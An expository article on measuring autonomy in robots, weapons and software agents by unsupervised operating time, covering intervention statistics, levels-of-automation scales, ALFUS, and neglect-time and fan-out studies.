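# Measuring autonomy by how long a system runs unsupervised, from robots to software agents

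## What counts as running without supervision, and how it is timed

Autonomy, in engineering, is the degree to which a machine does its work without a person controlling it. Robots, self-driving cars, and newer AI software that carries out whole tasks on a computer all have some autonomy. Engineers have tried many ways of measuring it. One of the simplest is to time how long the machine runs before a person steps in, where a longer run counts as more autonomy.

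The roboticist George Bekey defined autonomy this way in a 2005 book. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, restated the definition as the capacity to operate in the real world "without any form of external control for extended periods of time". No machine would meet this definition literally, because people program robots and switch them on. They therefore loosened it to apply only after activation, require independence in some areas of operation rather than all, and not count programming as external control.

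Some later definitions keep the human operator's absence but drop duration. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, quote the robotics definition as operating "without a human operator for a protracted period of time", then replace it with the extent to which a system is designed to work without its user. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), also leaves duration out and refers only to acting "without direct external guidance". Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition of autonomy. In 178 of those, it meant that the operator does not intervene while the robot runs. Another 238 papers used "autonomous" only as a label.

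The words about time are optional, but they make the definition measurable. Timing a system requires no theory of intelligence and no inspection of its internals, and the same units work for a vacuum cleaner and a spacecraft. The Australian Army Research Centre has rated weapons this way, giving "minutes to hours" for the SGR-A1, a sentry gun overlooking the Korean Demilitarised Zone, and "hours to days" for the Captor, a naval mine that launches a torpedo.

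Hew (2006), in *The Generation of Situational Awareness within Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Australian defence department, measured autonomy as the time between a system's references to a human being for input. That time is under 5 seconds for a word processor's find-and-replace function, which checks with the user at each match. It averages more than 20 minutes for the Mars rovers and more than an hour for the Hubble Space Telescope. It is infinite for "Replace All" in the same word processor, and for a land mine, which takes no further human input once a soldier has armed it.

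Lin and colleagues thought the measure should be dropped in discussions of ethics and risk because it makes a land mine infinitely autonomous. They argued that the problems in those discussions come from a system making choices that nobody predicted or wanted, and a land mine makes no choices. That seems too quick, given how much harm land mines do without choosing anything. Hew's treatment is more useful. It keeps time as the measure of autonomy and adds two other scales, one for how much information the system uses about its surroundings (a single bit for a pressure-activated mine) and one for how severe the consequences of its actions are. By Hew's account, the mine was good enough technology for the open battlefields of 1917 but unacceptable after 1997 to the countries that signed the Ottawa Convention, although its autonomy was infinite in both periods.

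### Four questions behind one number

If a company announces that its machine ran for 30 hours on its own, readers learn only how long it ran. The figure doesn't show how long the machine could have been left with acceptable results, how hard the work was, or who had to watch, though a reader might take it as an answer to any of these questions.

How long a system runs unsupervised is separate from whether its results stay acceptable. Hew's Mars rovers run unsupervised for 20 minutes because a radio signal takes that long to make the trip, so no engineer on Earth can step in sooner. A rover that spends the whole interval stuck against a rock is credited with the same 20 minutes as one that keeps driving. Finding out how long a machine can safely go unattended requires leaving it alone and checking what happens to its work, which is the idea behind neglect time, the measure of robot autonomy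 that Olsen and Goodrich proposed. An ordinary operating log can understate that time if the operator steps in too early, or overstate it if the operator is away when the machine needs help.

Good behaviour can shorten the time a system runs unsupervised. When Hubble meets a condition its software does not recognise, it enters a "safe mode" and calls for human help, which happened repeatedly early in its career. Each call ends an interval, even though calling is the right response. A telescope that kept operating instead would have had longer intervals until it broke. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, treats handing control to a human operator as an ordinary action for an autonomous system. On that view, autonomy is how much choice people have delegated to the system within set limits, and it does not require people to be absent.

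The time a system runs unsupervised does not measure how difficult its task is. "Replace All" does the same job as find-and-replace without the confirmation prompts, and removing them is enough to raise the unsupervised time from 5 seconds to infinity. Feng and colleagues describe a program whose only tool is a calculator and which runs continuously in the background, doing large numbers of sums unsupervised. By their definition it is highly autonomous, even though it can do almost nothing. Kim and colleagues give a more extreme example, a robot that wanders at random with no operator and no task. Time horizons, now a common measure for AI systems, do account for difficulty, by timing how long the same task takes a human expert.

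The length of a run doesn't show who had to watch. A sentry gun listed at "minutes to hours" could have a soldier watching a screen the whole time or nobody at the guard post. These arrangements differ in cost and in who answers for a mistake.

### Watching without stepping in

The usual definitions of autonomy don't clearly separate supervision from intervention. Kim and colleagues report that the predominant definition in human-robot interaction is the degree to which a robot operates "without continuous supervision or intervention". An intervention is any act by a person that changes what a running system does, such as taking over the controls, correcting it, approving a step, answering its question or resetting it. Supervision means that a person is watching and able to intervene, whether or not they ever do.

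The clearest example is the safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car during road tests, ready to take over. (California requires companies to report these takeovers, which it calls disengagements.) If the driver works an eight-hour shift and never touches the wheel, the car has gone eight hours without an intervention. But its unsupervised operating duration, the time it ran with nobody watching or intervening, is zero. The company saved no labour on that shift, and the driver was there to stop the car if it swerved at a cyclist.

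On the OECD's scale of autonomy, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a "human-on-the-loop" system acts on its own unless a person steps in to stop it. At the next level up, "human-out-of-the-loop", human involvement ends. A system could remain at the human-on-the-loop level for years without anyone intervening.

A run without interventions is better evidence of good performance when somebody was watching. If an alert safety driver saw nothing to correct in eight hours, that is decent evidence that the car drove well. If a robot mowed a field for eight hours with nobody there, the lack of interventions mainly reflects the absence of anyone to intervene, so someone has to inspect the field to judge the work. But a supervised run is weaker evidence of how the system will perform alone, because companies usually test under supervision only in conditions where they trust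 the supervisor to catch errors.

The same distinction applies to language-model agents, which take up much of the later history of this measure. A language model is an AI system that produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it reaches the goal or stops for human input. This loop lets an agent keep working for hours after a single instruction. Definitions of an agent vary, however. Lassiter and Bent found no standard one, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's stress different properties.

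People supervising a software agent usually intervene by approving an action, answering a question, or undoing a change, rather than by taking over the controls. Lassiter and Bent list a "human intervention rate" that counts manual approvals, rollbacks, and other corrections, either averaged over tasks or divided by the number of steps the agent took. Neither version measures time, so an agent that takes a thousand steps an hour can have a very low rate per step and still interrupt someone every ten minutes.

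### Working through a log

The standard way to convert interventions into hours is to calculate the mean time between interventions, which is total operating time divided by the number of interventions. For example, if a machine runs for five stretches of 1, 1, 2, 6 and 30 hours, and each ends when a person intervenes, the mean is 40 hours divided by five, or 8 hours. The median stretch is 2 hours and the longest is 30.

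All three figures are correct, but they give very different impressions. None of the five stretches was close to 8 hours long. One long run supplied three quarters of the operating time and largely determines the mean.

If nobody had intervened and the 30-hour stretch had ended only because the test did, statisticians would call it a censored interval. The machine ran for at least 30 hours without needing anyone, but we don't know how much longer it would have gone.

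| Treatment of the last stretch | Operating time | Interventions | Mean time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count its end as an intervention | 40 hours | 5 | 8 hours |
| Leave the stretch out | 10 hours | 4 | 2.5 hours |
| Keep the hours, count no intervention | 40 hours | 4 | 10 hours |

Counting the end of the test as an intervention adds one that never happened. Leaving out the unfinished stretch is worse, because long stretches are the most likely to be still running when a test ends, so discarding them excludes the machine's best performance. Keeping the hours and counting four interventions is correct if interventions come at a constant rate, so that the chance of needing one in the next hour is the same however long the machine has been running.

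Assuming a constant rate justifies dividing the number of interventions by the total hours. If the rate is λ interventions per hour, the probability of a stretch lasting t hours without one is e^(−λt), and the probability density for a stretch that ends with an intervention at exactly t hours is λe^(−λt). The product of the four densities and the censored stretch's probability is λ⁴e^(−40λ), which is largest when λ = 4/40, or one intervention every 10 hours. The censored stretch adds 30 hours to the exponent but no intervention to the count. The calculation also assumes that the test ended for reasons unrelated to the machine. If the engineers stopped the test because the machine was starting to behave strangely, counting the 30 hours this way makes it look more reliable than it is.

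Four interventions are too few to estimate the mean time between interventions precisely. Assuming the test was planned to last 40 hours, the 95% confidence interval for that mean is about 4 to 37 hours.

If a system averages 10 hours between interventions and they occur at a constant rate, the chance that it runs for 10 hours without one is e^(−1), or about 37%. A person who wanted a 95% chance of not being needed could leave it for only about half an hour.

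The rate in this log was probably not constant. If the stretches happened in the order given, all four interventions fell in the first 10 of the 40 hours, which would happen only about once in 256 tries if the rate were constant. Several explanations would produce the same log. The engineers may have fixed a fault after the fourth intervention, in which case the 10-hour average understates how long the machine now runs between interventions. They may instead have moved it to easier work, or the supervisor may have stopped paying attention while the machine went on making the same mistakes.

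The mean also depends on which interventions the analyst counts. If two of the four were routine approvals that no one would have refused, and the analyst counts only corrections, the mean doubles to 20 hours even though the machine's behavior hasn't changed. A developer could get much the same effect by removing the approval prompts. Hew's version of the measure, by contrast, times only when the system itself turns to a person, so it would not fall even if a supervisor took the controls unasked every few minutes.

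If nobody intervenes during a test, dividing the hours by the number of interventions is impossible, and the data can support only a lower limit on the mean time between interventions. Under the same constant-rate assumption, 30 hours without an intervention show with 95% confidence that the mean is above 10 hours. To support a claim of 30 hours at that confidence, the machine would have to run for about 90 hours without an intervention, with someone watching the whole time.

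## Levels that grade who decides, 1978 to 2014

How often a machine needs a person depends partly on how its designers divided the work between them. A machine that needs approval for every action will stop constantly, however capable it is. Since 1978, engineers have graded this division of work on scales of "levels of autonomy" or "levels of automation", where each level specifies which decisions the machine makes and which a person makes.

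The best-known scale came out of research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms. Divers were working at depths that put their lives at risk, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could replace them. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank suggested automating part of the job instead, with a person assigning tasks to the machine and then monitoring it. They called this supervisory control.

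A student in their laboratory at MIT was building an arm that worked this way. The operator placed the gripper on a nut and recorded the position. The arm then repeatedly turned the nut and pulled until the resistance was low enough to show that the nut was off the bolt.

Most later writers cite the scale in a condensed form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
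| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports it if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports it if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At levels 1 to 5, nothing happens until a person acts, so the nut stays on the bolt if the operator falls asleep. At level 6, the computer goes ahead unless somebody stops it, so it would remove the nut while the operator slept. At levels 7 to 10, the person has no veto, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards.

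Level 6 is the only level that mentions time, and its wording has changed. In the 1978 table, the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". In the condensed list that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the human has "a restricted time to veto". Neither version specifies how much time the human gets, though that largely determines whether the veto is useful.

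Suppose one operator looks after five arms, watching each for a minute in turn, and each arm announces its next action at a random moment, then waits 30 seconds before acting. The operator catches an announcement only if it comes during the minute of watching or in the 30 seconds before, which is 1.5 minutes out of every 5, or 30% of the time. The other 70% of actions go ahead before the operator has seen them. To make sure the operator sees every announcement in time, the arms would have to wait at least four minutes, plus the time a person needs to judge the action, but they are at level 6 with either waiting time.

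### One step of a job

The title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". At level 10, therefore, the computer had full control of one such step, perhaps a single turn of the nut, but not necessarily of the rest of the dive. Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers stretched the scale to cover whole systems of people and machines. Sheridan seems to have agreed, and remarked with some surprise that people took the levels more seriously than expected. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that in 2018 Sheridan said the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation" and criticised the US road-safety regulator's levels for automated vehicles as poorly suited to their purpose.

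Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher level always means more autonomy. A computer that only fetches options sits near the bottom of the scale. But if it can leave out options the person has no other way of learning about, it may influence the outcome more than a computer that picks one option from a list the person wrote.

A single scale of autonomy combines two properties that Johnson and colleagues call self-sufficiency, the ability to do the work without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. They describe a computer that finds the options, chooses one and carries it out, but only when a person requests or approves each stage. The computer is fully self-sufficient but has no self-direction, and calling it "semi-autonomous" because it falls around the middle of a ten-point scale hides both facts. Timing a machine between interventions also mixes the two properties,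 since an operator may step in because the machine is stuck or because the rules require approval.

### Four grades for one system

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly addressed this by splitting a machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They graded each function from low to high, so each system has four grades.

For example, a vehicle might check the legs of an oil platform for cracks. It records each leg with cameras and sonar along a preset path with nobody steering, so it grades high on gathering information. Software compares the images with last year's and marks the changes, but an engineer reviews the marks, so the grade for analysis is medium. The engineer alone chooses which marks deserve a closer look, so the grade for decision is low. A mechanical arm then scrapes the seaweed off and takes a close-up by itself,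 so the grade for action is high. A single grade for the vehicle would be about medium and would not show that the machine makes none of the choices about where to look closely.

They also proposed that designers choose the grades by considering first how a given amount of automation affects the people using it, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. In the platform example, an engineer who sees only the images the software has marked may get worse at spotting cracks that the software misses. That counts against automating the analysis further, even if the software is usually right.

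Johnson and colleagues thought the four functions confirmed that different kinds of work need different treatment, but still ignored how the functions depend on one another. This criticism seems fair. If the platform's operators make the software more sensitive, it will mark more cracks, and the engineer will have more decisions to make even though the decision grade hasn't changed.

### Adding the task and the surroundings

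None of these grades reflects how hard the job is. A US working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to include difficulty in a framework called ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems). *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007) presents it as a general set of measures for unmanned systems, with possible uses in the military, homeland security and manufacturing. The measures fall along three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from humans. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* stresses that ALFUS is a model for combining the results of several tests into one autonomy level, not a test itself.

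The third axis includes operator time. A robot is more independent if people spend a smaller share of the mission attending to it and interact with it less often. Counting both makes sense because one six-minute session and twelve half-minute sessions each take up 5% of a two-hour mission, but the twelve sessions interrupt the operator about every ten minutes, which makes it difficult to do anything else.

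Suppose a cart follows a painted line across a warehouse, and a robot searches a collapsed building for survivors. Each works for two hours and needs its operator twice, for three minutes each time. They are equally independent from humans, but the search robot has a much harder mission and environment. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for these two and for a bomb-disposal robot that a person steers throughout, and combines the three axes by averaging them with equal weight.

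| Robot | Mission | Environment | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse cart | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Search robot | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Bomb-disposal robot | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

The search robot gets twice the cart's overall score for the same demands on its operator. The extra axes are meant to produce this difference, so that a trivial machine can't score well merely because it needs nobody. But the bomb-disposal robot also beats the cart, even though a person controls its every movement, because averaging lets a hard job make up for a complete lack of independence. Multiplying the scores instead would give the bomb-disposal robot zero, the cart 18 and the search robot 504, which is a more sensible order for a measure of autonomy. The ranking therefore depends on the rule for combining the axes as well as on the measurements, and readers can't tell from the final number alone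 which rule was used.

### Choosing a level for a service robot

In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers set out a framework for designers to use in deciding what a robot should do, before there is a robot to measure. They published a shorter version in a journal in 2014. They focused on service robots, which help people at home or at work, and thought designers should ask "what should a robot do, and to what extent" rather than what it can do.

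The designer starts with the task and the place where the robot will do it, then divides the sensing, planning and acting between robot and person. That division puts the robot somewhere on a ten-point scale from manual control to full autonomy. The designer then checks how that level is likely to affect people, such as whether they would accept the robot, trust it about as much as it deserves, and know what it was doing. If the level fails the check, the designer tries another.

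Beer and colleagues say a designer should consider, among other things, how critical a task is and who is accountable for it. A robot that brings an elderly person their pills may have easy surroundings, with a flat floor and a cabinet that never moves, but the wrong bottle could kill someone. A sensible designer might let the robot find its own way to the cabinet and have a person confirm the bottle, even if the robot reads labels well.

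In the 2014 version, a higher level does not always mean a longer unsupervised operating time. At the seventh level, "shared control with robot initiative", the robot does the whole task and asks for help if it runs into difficulty, so a person can leave the room and come back when it calls. At the ninth, "supervisory control", the robot also does the whole task, but a person continuously monitors it and can override it. Its unsupervised operating duration is therefore zero, although this level is only one step below full autonomy. Beer and colleagues ordered the levels by how much of the sensing, planning and acting the robot does, but someone who wants to save labour might prefer the seventh level to the ninth.

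### The Pentagon's advisers against levels

By 2012 the US armed services had spent years writing levels of autonomy and using them to plan new equipment. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) called for an end to this. The board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies on levels. It found them unhelpful for design and thought that arguing over definitions had wasted time and money. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* links the board's decision to how rarely published levels agree. At level 7, for example, a machine on Sheridan and Verplank's scale acts and then reports, while one on Beer and colleagues' scale asks for help when it needs it.

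The board's best argument is that a machine can be at several levels at once. A military drone might hold its altitude without consulting anyone (level 10 on the 1978 scale), fly around a storm unless its pilot objects (level 6), and fire a weapon only after the pilot approves (level 5). The levels also change during a flight. Many drones, for example, return to base by themselves if the radio link fails. Any single level would misdescribe most of what this drone does. Averaging the three gives level 7, at which a machine acts and then informs the human, and this would wrongly suggest that the drone fires without approval.

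The board also objected that military planners treated the levels as a roadmap, funding whatever computer functions the next level called for rather than working out what the crew and the machine could best do together. According to the board, this produced brittle designs that worked in expected conditions but needed extra staff in others, so a programme could move up the scale and end up needing more people. This is an expert panel's judgement rather than a measured effect, but it is a plausible result of setting targets for the machine alone.

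The board proposed that designers examine a system in three ways instead of using levels. First, they should consider everyone who uses it, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. Second, they should go through the mission from start to finish, since takeoff may call for a different division of work from the hours that follow. Third, they should make trade-offs explicit, such as the one between getting the best result in familiar situations and coping with unfamiliar ones.

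The board went too far in claiming that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree. Nobody is watching a land mine that a soldier buried decades ago, and nobody could intervene to stop it. The claim is true only if supervision includes limits that engineers set in advance, and a definition that broad would be useless for working out how many people a system needs.

The board also conceded that Sheridan's levels began as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment. The levels can still be defended, because the board's own plan requires designers to allocate each function explicitly to the person or the computer. Someone still has to specify whether the pilot must approve a change of route (level 5), may veto it (level 6), or only hears about it later (level 7). The 1978 scale does this well when applied to one function in one phase of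 a mission, which is close to the use its title described.

Wickens, who co-wrote the four-function version, defended it as an aid to design in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), a response to doubts from the human-factors researcher David Kaber. He argued that more automation tends to improve performance while it works but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. If that is right, a designer who knows the degree of automation can expect a certain kind of trouble and prepare for it. Jamieson and Skraaning, in their own response to Kaber, were less confident. They agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, and wanted research to move away from artificial, tightly constrained situations. The case for levels is therefore stronger for recording who has which duty than for predicting how well people will perform it.

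Levels remained in use despite the board's objections. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) still used the term "levels of autonomy", and other groups went on to write levels for cars and later for software agents. The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from an air-power think tank, warned that the lack of a shared understanding of autonomy could confuse the development of aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed ones. It noted that ALFUS does not specifically address unmanned aircraft, and recommended that the Air Force create a new framework that includes levels.

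### What a level leaves out

The platform-inspection vehicle shows why a level can't be converted into a mean time between interventions. On an eight-hour inspection of a badly corroded leg, the software might mark 40 places, and the engineer would have to choose every 12 minutes on average. On a new leg with two marks, it would be every four hours. The vehicle has the same four grades on both legs. ALFUS does measure the operator's time and the frequency of contact, but it combines them with other scores, and the result doesn't show the separate figures.

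A high level doesn't mean a system runs for long, either. A car's airbag decides to inflate without human input, which puts it at level 10, and finishes inflating in a fraction of a second. A spacecraft that needs approval for each course correction is at level 5 for that decision, and might coast for months between corrections.

The levels also leave out how much harm a mistake could do. A robot lawnmower that changes its route and a hospital pump that changes a patient's dose of morphine are both at level 7 if they report the change afterwards. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to weigh that harm when choosing a level, as did Beer and colleagues, but the level doesn't show whether a designer did so. It also doesn't help a nurse decide how long to leave the pump alone, which depends on how quickly a wrong dose becomes dangerous.

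## Neglect time: how long a robot can be ignored, 2001 to 2010

In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University began measuring how quickly a robot's performance drops when nobody attends to it. They wanted one person to run several robots at once, which is possible only if each robot can keep working while the operator deals with the others.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich called robots that never need a person "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They thought people want robots that do as asked while taking up as little of their attention as possible.

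### The neglect curve

Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, graphed a robot's effectiveness against how long its operator had neglected it. The shape of the curve depends on how the operator controls the robot. With joystick control (teleoperation), effectiveness starts high and drops almost vertically when the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot starts lower, but its effectiveness doesn't fall with neglect. The one they used could only wander and make a map. A robot following waypoints is in between, since it works well until it runs out of them.

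They treated neglect as a kind of time delay. By their figures, communication between the Earth and the Moon has a delay of about 5 seconds, and looking away from a robot in the next room for 5 seconds affects it in much the same way. Methods that engineers had developed for distant vehicles could therefore help with neglected robots.

Olsen and Goodrich got a number from the curve by choosing a threshold, the lowest performance the operator will accept. The neglect time is how long the robot can be ignored before its performance falls below that threshold. Their example was a robot that travels through a forest in whatever direction it is given and stops at the first tree or rock. Making the forest larger doesn't change the robot's neglect time, but packing the trees more densely shortens it.

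### From neglect time to fan-out

The other quantity they needed was interaction time, which is how long a person must attend to a robot before it can be ignored again. The two times give three measures:

- Attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)
- Free time = 1 − attention demand
- Fan-out = 1 / attention demand

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at once. If a robot needs 1 minute of attention and then runs acceptably for 9, its attention demand is 1/10, the operator's free time is 90%, and the fan-out is 10. The operator can spend the 9 free minutes on nine other robots, one minute each, before the first needs attention again. A car that someone is steering has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

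The result depends heavily on the threshold and the surroundings. Suppose a warehouse robot works at 90% of its capacity when the operator turns away, then loses 5 percentage points a minute in a tidy warehouse or 10 in a cluttered one. If each interaction takes a minute, the figures are:

| Warehouse | Lowest acceptable performance | Neglect time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 45% | 9 minutes | 10 |
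| Tidy | 70% | 4 minutes | 5 |
| Cluttered | 45% | 4.5 minutes | 5.5 |
| Cluttered | 70% | 2 minutes | 3 |

The robot is the same in all four rows. A manufacturer could advertise a fan-out of 10 for it and a dissatisfied customer could measure 3, and both would have done the calculation correctly. (In practice the interaction time would change too, because an operator who lets performance fall further may need longer to restore it.)

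A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to reach its destination. They also imagined a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run unaided for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that its attention demand went up.

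### Measuring the curve by distracting people

To measure a neglect curve, researchers have to make people neglect a robot. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, did this by giving them a secondary task. Forty students with no experience of the robots each guided two simulated robots through mazes in three ten-minute sessions. When a student finished with one robot, the software kept them away from it for a set time, from 5 seconds to a minute depending on the type of control. Meanwhile, the student guided the other robot or, if both were off limits, did two-digit arithmetic. The researchers continuously scored each robot on how fast it was approaching its goal, as a share of its top speed.

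They compared a joystick, "point-to-point" commands such as "turn left at the next intersection", and "scripted" control, in which the student placed a series of waypoints on a map. In moderately complex mazes, scripted robots were still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots under the other two kinds of control were at or near zero.

Crandall and Goodrich report in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* that neglected joystick robots reached peak performance within a few seconds, while the other two kinds took about ten seconds longer. But *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) put the joystick robots' neglect time at only about half a second, because students had to let go of the joystick to use the mouse, and the robot stopped when they did. This figure partly reflects the design of the controls, because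 a joystick robot that kept moving forward would have scored differently, though it might have collided with something.

All three kinds of robot generally did worse in more complex mazes. This finding is less informative because the researchers estimated complexity partly from how often the robot changed speed and direction, so a robot that did this needlessly in an easy maze would raise the maze's estimated complexity.

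Crandall and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris as the secondary task. Point-to-point control reached higher performance than scripted control, but its performance fell faster. Scripted control had done better in the simulator. The real robot's estimate of its position was often wrong, so it didn't always go to the waypoints the students had set.

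They also checked whether curves from individual robots could predict how a team would do. They used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly one person with three robots would find nine goals, then compared the predictions with the results of 24 other people. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes with mostly point-to-point robots, people finished much faster than predicted. The formulas assume that each robot has its own job, but here any robot could collect any goal, so people parked robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear near one. The predictions still ranked the different teams almost correctly, which is enough for choosing between designs.

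### A busy robot may still need watching

In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time without an operator. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal, and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the times people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed people redirecting robots before they reached a dead end, and giving them short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots to get around obstacles.

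Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, the time from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. It measures how long the robot stays busy, whether or not anyone could safely ignore it. If an operator doubts a robot's distance gauge and watches it all the way to a turn, the whole trip counts as activity time and none of it as neglect. The two are related by:

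Activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

Overlap is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. It is 1 for a car, which moves while the driver steers, and 0 for a factory robot that stands still during setup. Fan-out then becomes activity time divided by interaction time. For a robot that needs 1 minute of attention in every 10, fan-out is 10 if the robot works during the interaction and 9 if it doesn't, because one of the ten robots is always idle while the operator attends to it.

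To test the formula, Olsen and Wood built three kinds of simulated robot with identical controls. "Simple" robots stopped at any obstacle, "bounce" robots worked their way around small ones, and "plan" robots plotted a route through whatever their sensors could detect. Each participant had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to keep busy, and had to find 10 targets in an unexplored maze. The fan-out was the average number of robots moving. Some of the first participants just put in the time and collected their pay, so they switched to races between eight people, with cash prizes for the top three. With eight people in each of eight races, a competition produced 64 runs.

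| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Activity time, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Activity time, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 1.84 | 4.99 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 7.82 | 3.36 | 11.36 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 14.42 | 9.09 | 24.18 |

Smarter robots and emptier mazes both raised the fan-out, as expected. Olsen and Wood then divided activity time by fan-out to estimate interaction time, which they couldn't observe because much of it is spent thinking. If the formula is right, robots with the same controls should have the same estimated interaction time. The estimates ranged from 2.69 to 3.38 (the paper's tables give no unit) and did not differ statistically significantly within either competition.

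This supports the formula less than it seems to. If someone gives a command every 3 seconds and each command keeps a robot moving for 15 seconds, then on average five robots are moving, whatever the person does between commands. Dividing activity time by fan-out just gives the average time between commands. The experiment usefully showed that people gave commands at a similar pace with all three kinds of robot, but it didn't show that they spent all the time between commands attending to robots.

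Two further competitions showed how much fan-out depends on things other than the robot's intelligence. When Olsen and Wood lowered the screen resolution so that people had to scroll around the maze, fan-out for the plan robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97. When they made the bounce robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because the faster robots ran into trouble sooner.

People's beliefs about a robot also affect how long they ignore it. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had 60 people play the video game Snake while watching for a small robot to enter certain squares on a map. Rosenthal and Carter told half the participants that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. At first, that half concentrated more on the game than the others, but the difference had disappeared by the third trial. The robot followed the same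 set of paths for both groups, so the extra neglect at the start came from the explanation.

### Waiting and switching

A fan-out of 10 in the original example requires each robot to need help at the exact moment the operator finishes with the previous one, so that the operator is always busy. Real robots don't need help on such a regular schedule. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, with each period ending at a constant rate, queueing theory gives an average wait of about two minutes each time one of the ten robots needs help. The operator would also be idle about 17% of the time, because requests would bunch together at some times and leave gaps at others.

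Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

The wait depends on the number of robots, so using the formula takes trial and error. With seven of the robots in the example, the average wait is about 58 seconds and the formula gives a fan-out of 5.6, so seven is too many. With six, the wait is about 43 seconds and the formula gives 6.2, so random timing alone reduces the number of robots the operator can handle from ten to six.

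In Cummings and Mitchell's own study, people supervised four simulated military aircraft on a bombing mission, replanning routes and authorising weapons. Including wait times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed attention, rather than because of queues. Even with a highly automated system that required intervention only in exceptional cases, the prediction fell by 36%. Operators can miss problems through boredom as well as overwork, so giving the machines more autonomy doesn't necessarily remove this delay. Cummings and Mitchell presented even the corrected figure as an upper limit.

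Switching between robots also takes time. The operator has to choose which robot to help, then work out where it is and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich thought this second step was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. If it adds 30 seconds to each one-minute interaction, the fan-out in the original example drops from 10 to 7, not counting any time robots spend waiting for the operator.

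Software can choose which robot the operator attends to next, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a robot with a broken wheel. The operator would do best to abandon it, but a system that ranks robots by lack of progress would keep sending the operator back to it.

Waiting for human help matters most when the machine can't safely stop. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, considered remotely supervised cars that need a human driver at traffic circles. An earlier study of off-road driving had found remote interventions took 161 seconds on average. At that rate, if four cars needed help from one operator at once, the last would wait more than eight minutes.

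Nickerson and Skiena simulated staggering the cars' departures so that no two needed the driver at the same time. When difficult stretches made up 30% of the route, Olsen and Wood's formula predicted a fan-out of 3.3, but the simulation achieved 2.8 with the cars on different routes and 2.3 with all of them on the same route. Nickerson and Skiena suggested drawing drivers from a shared pool, as call centres do, which is relevant to staffing later driverless fleets.

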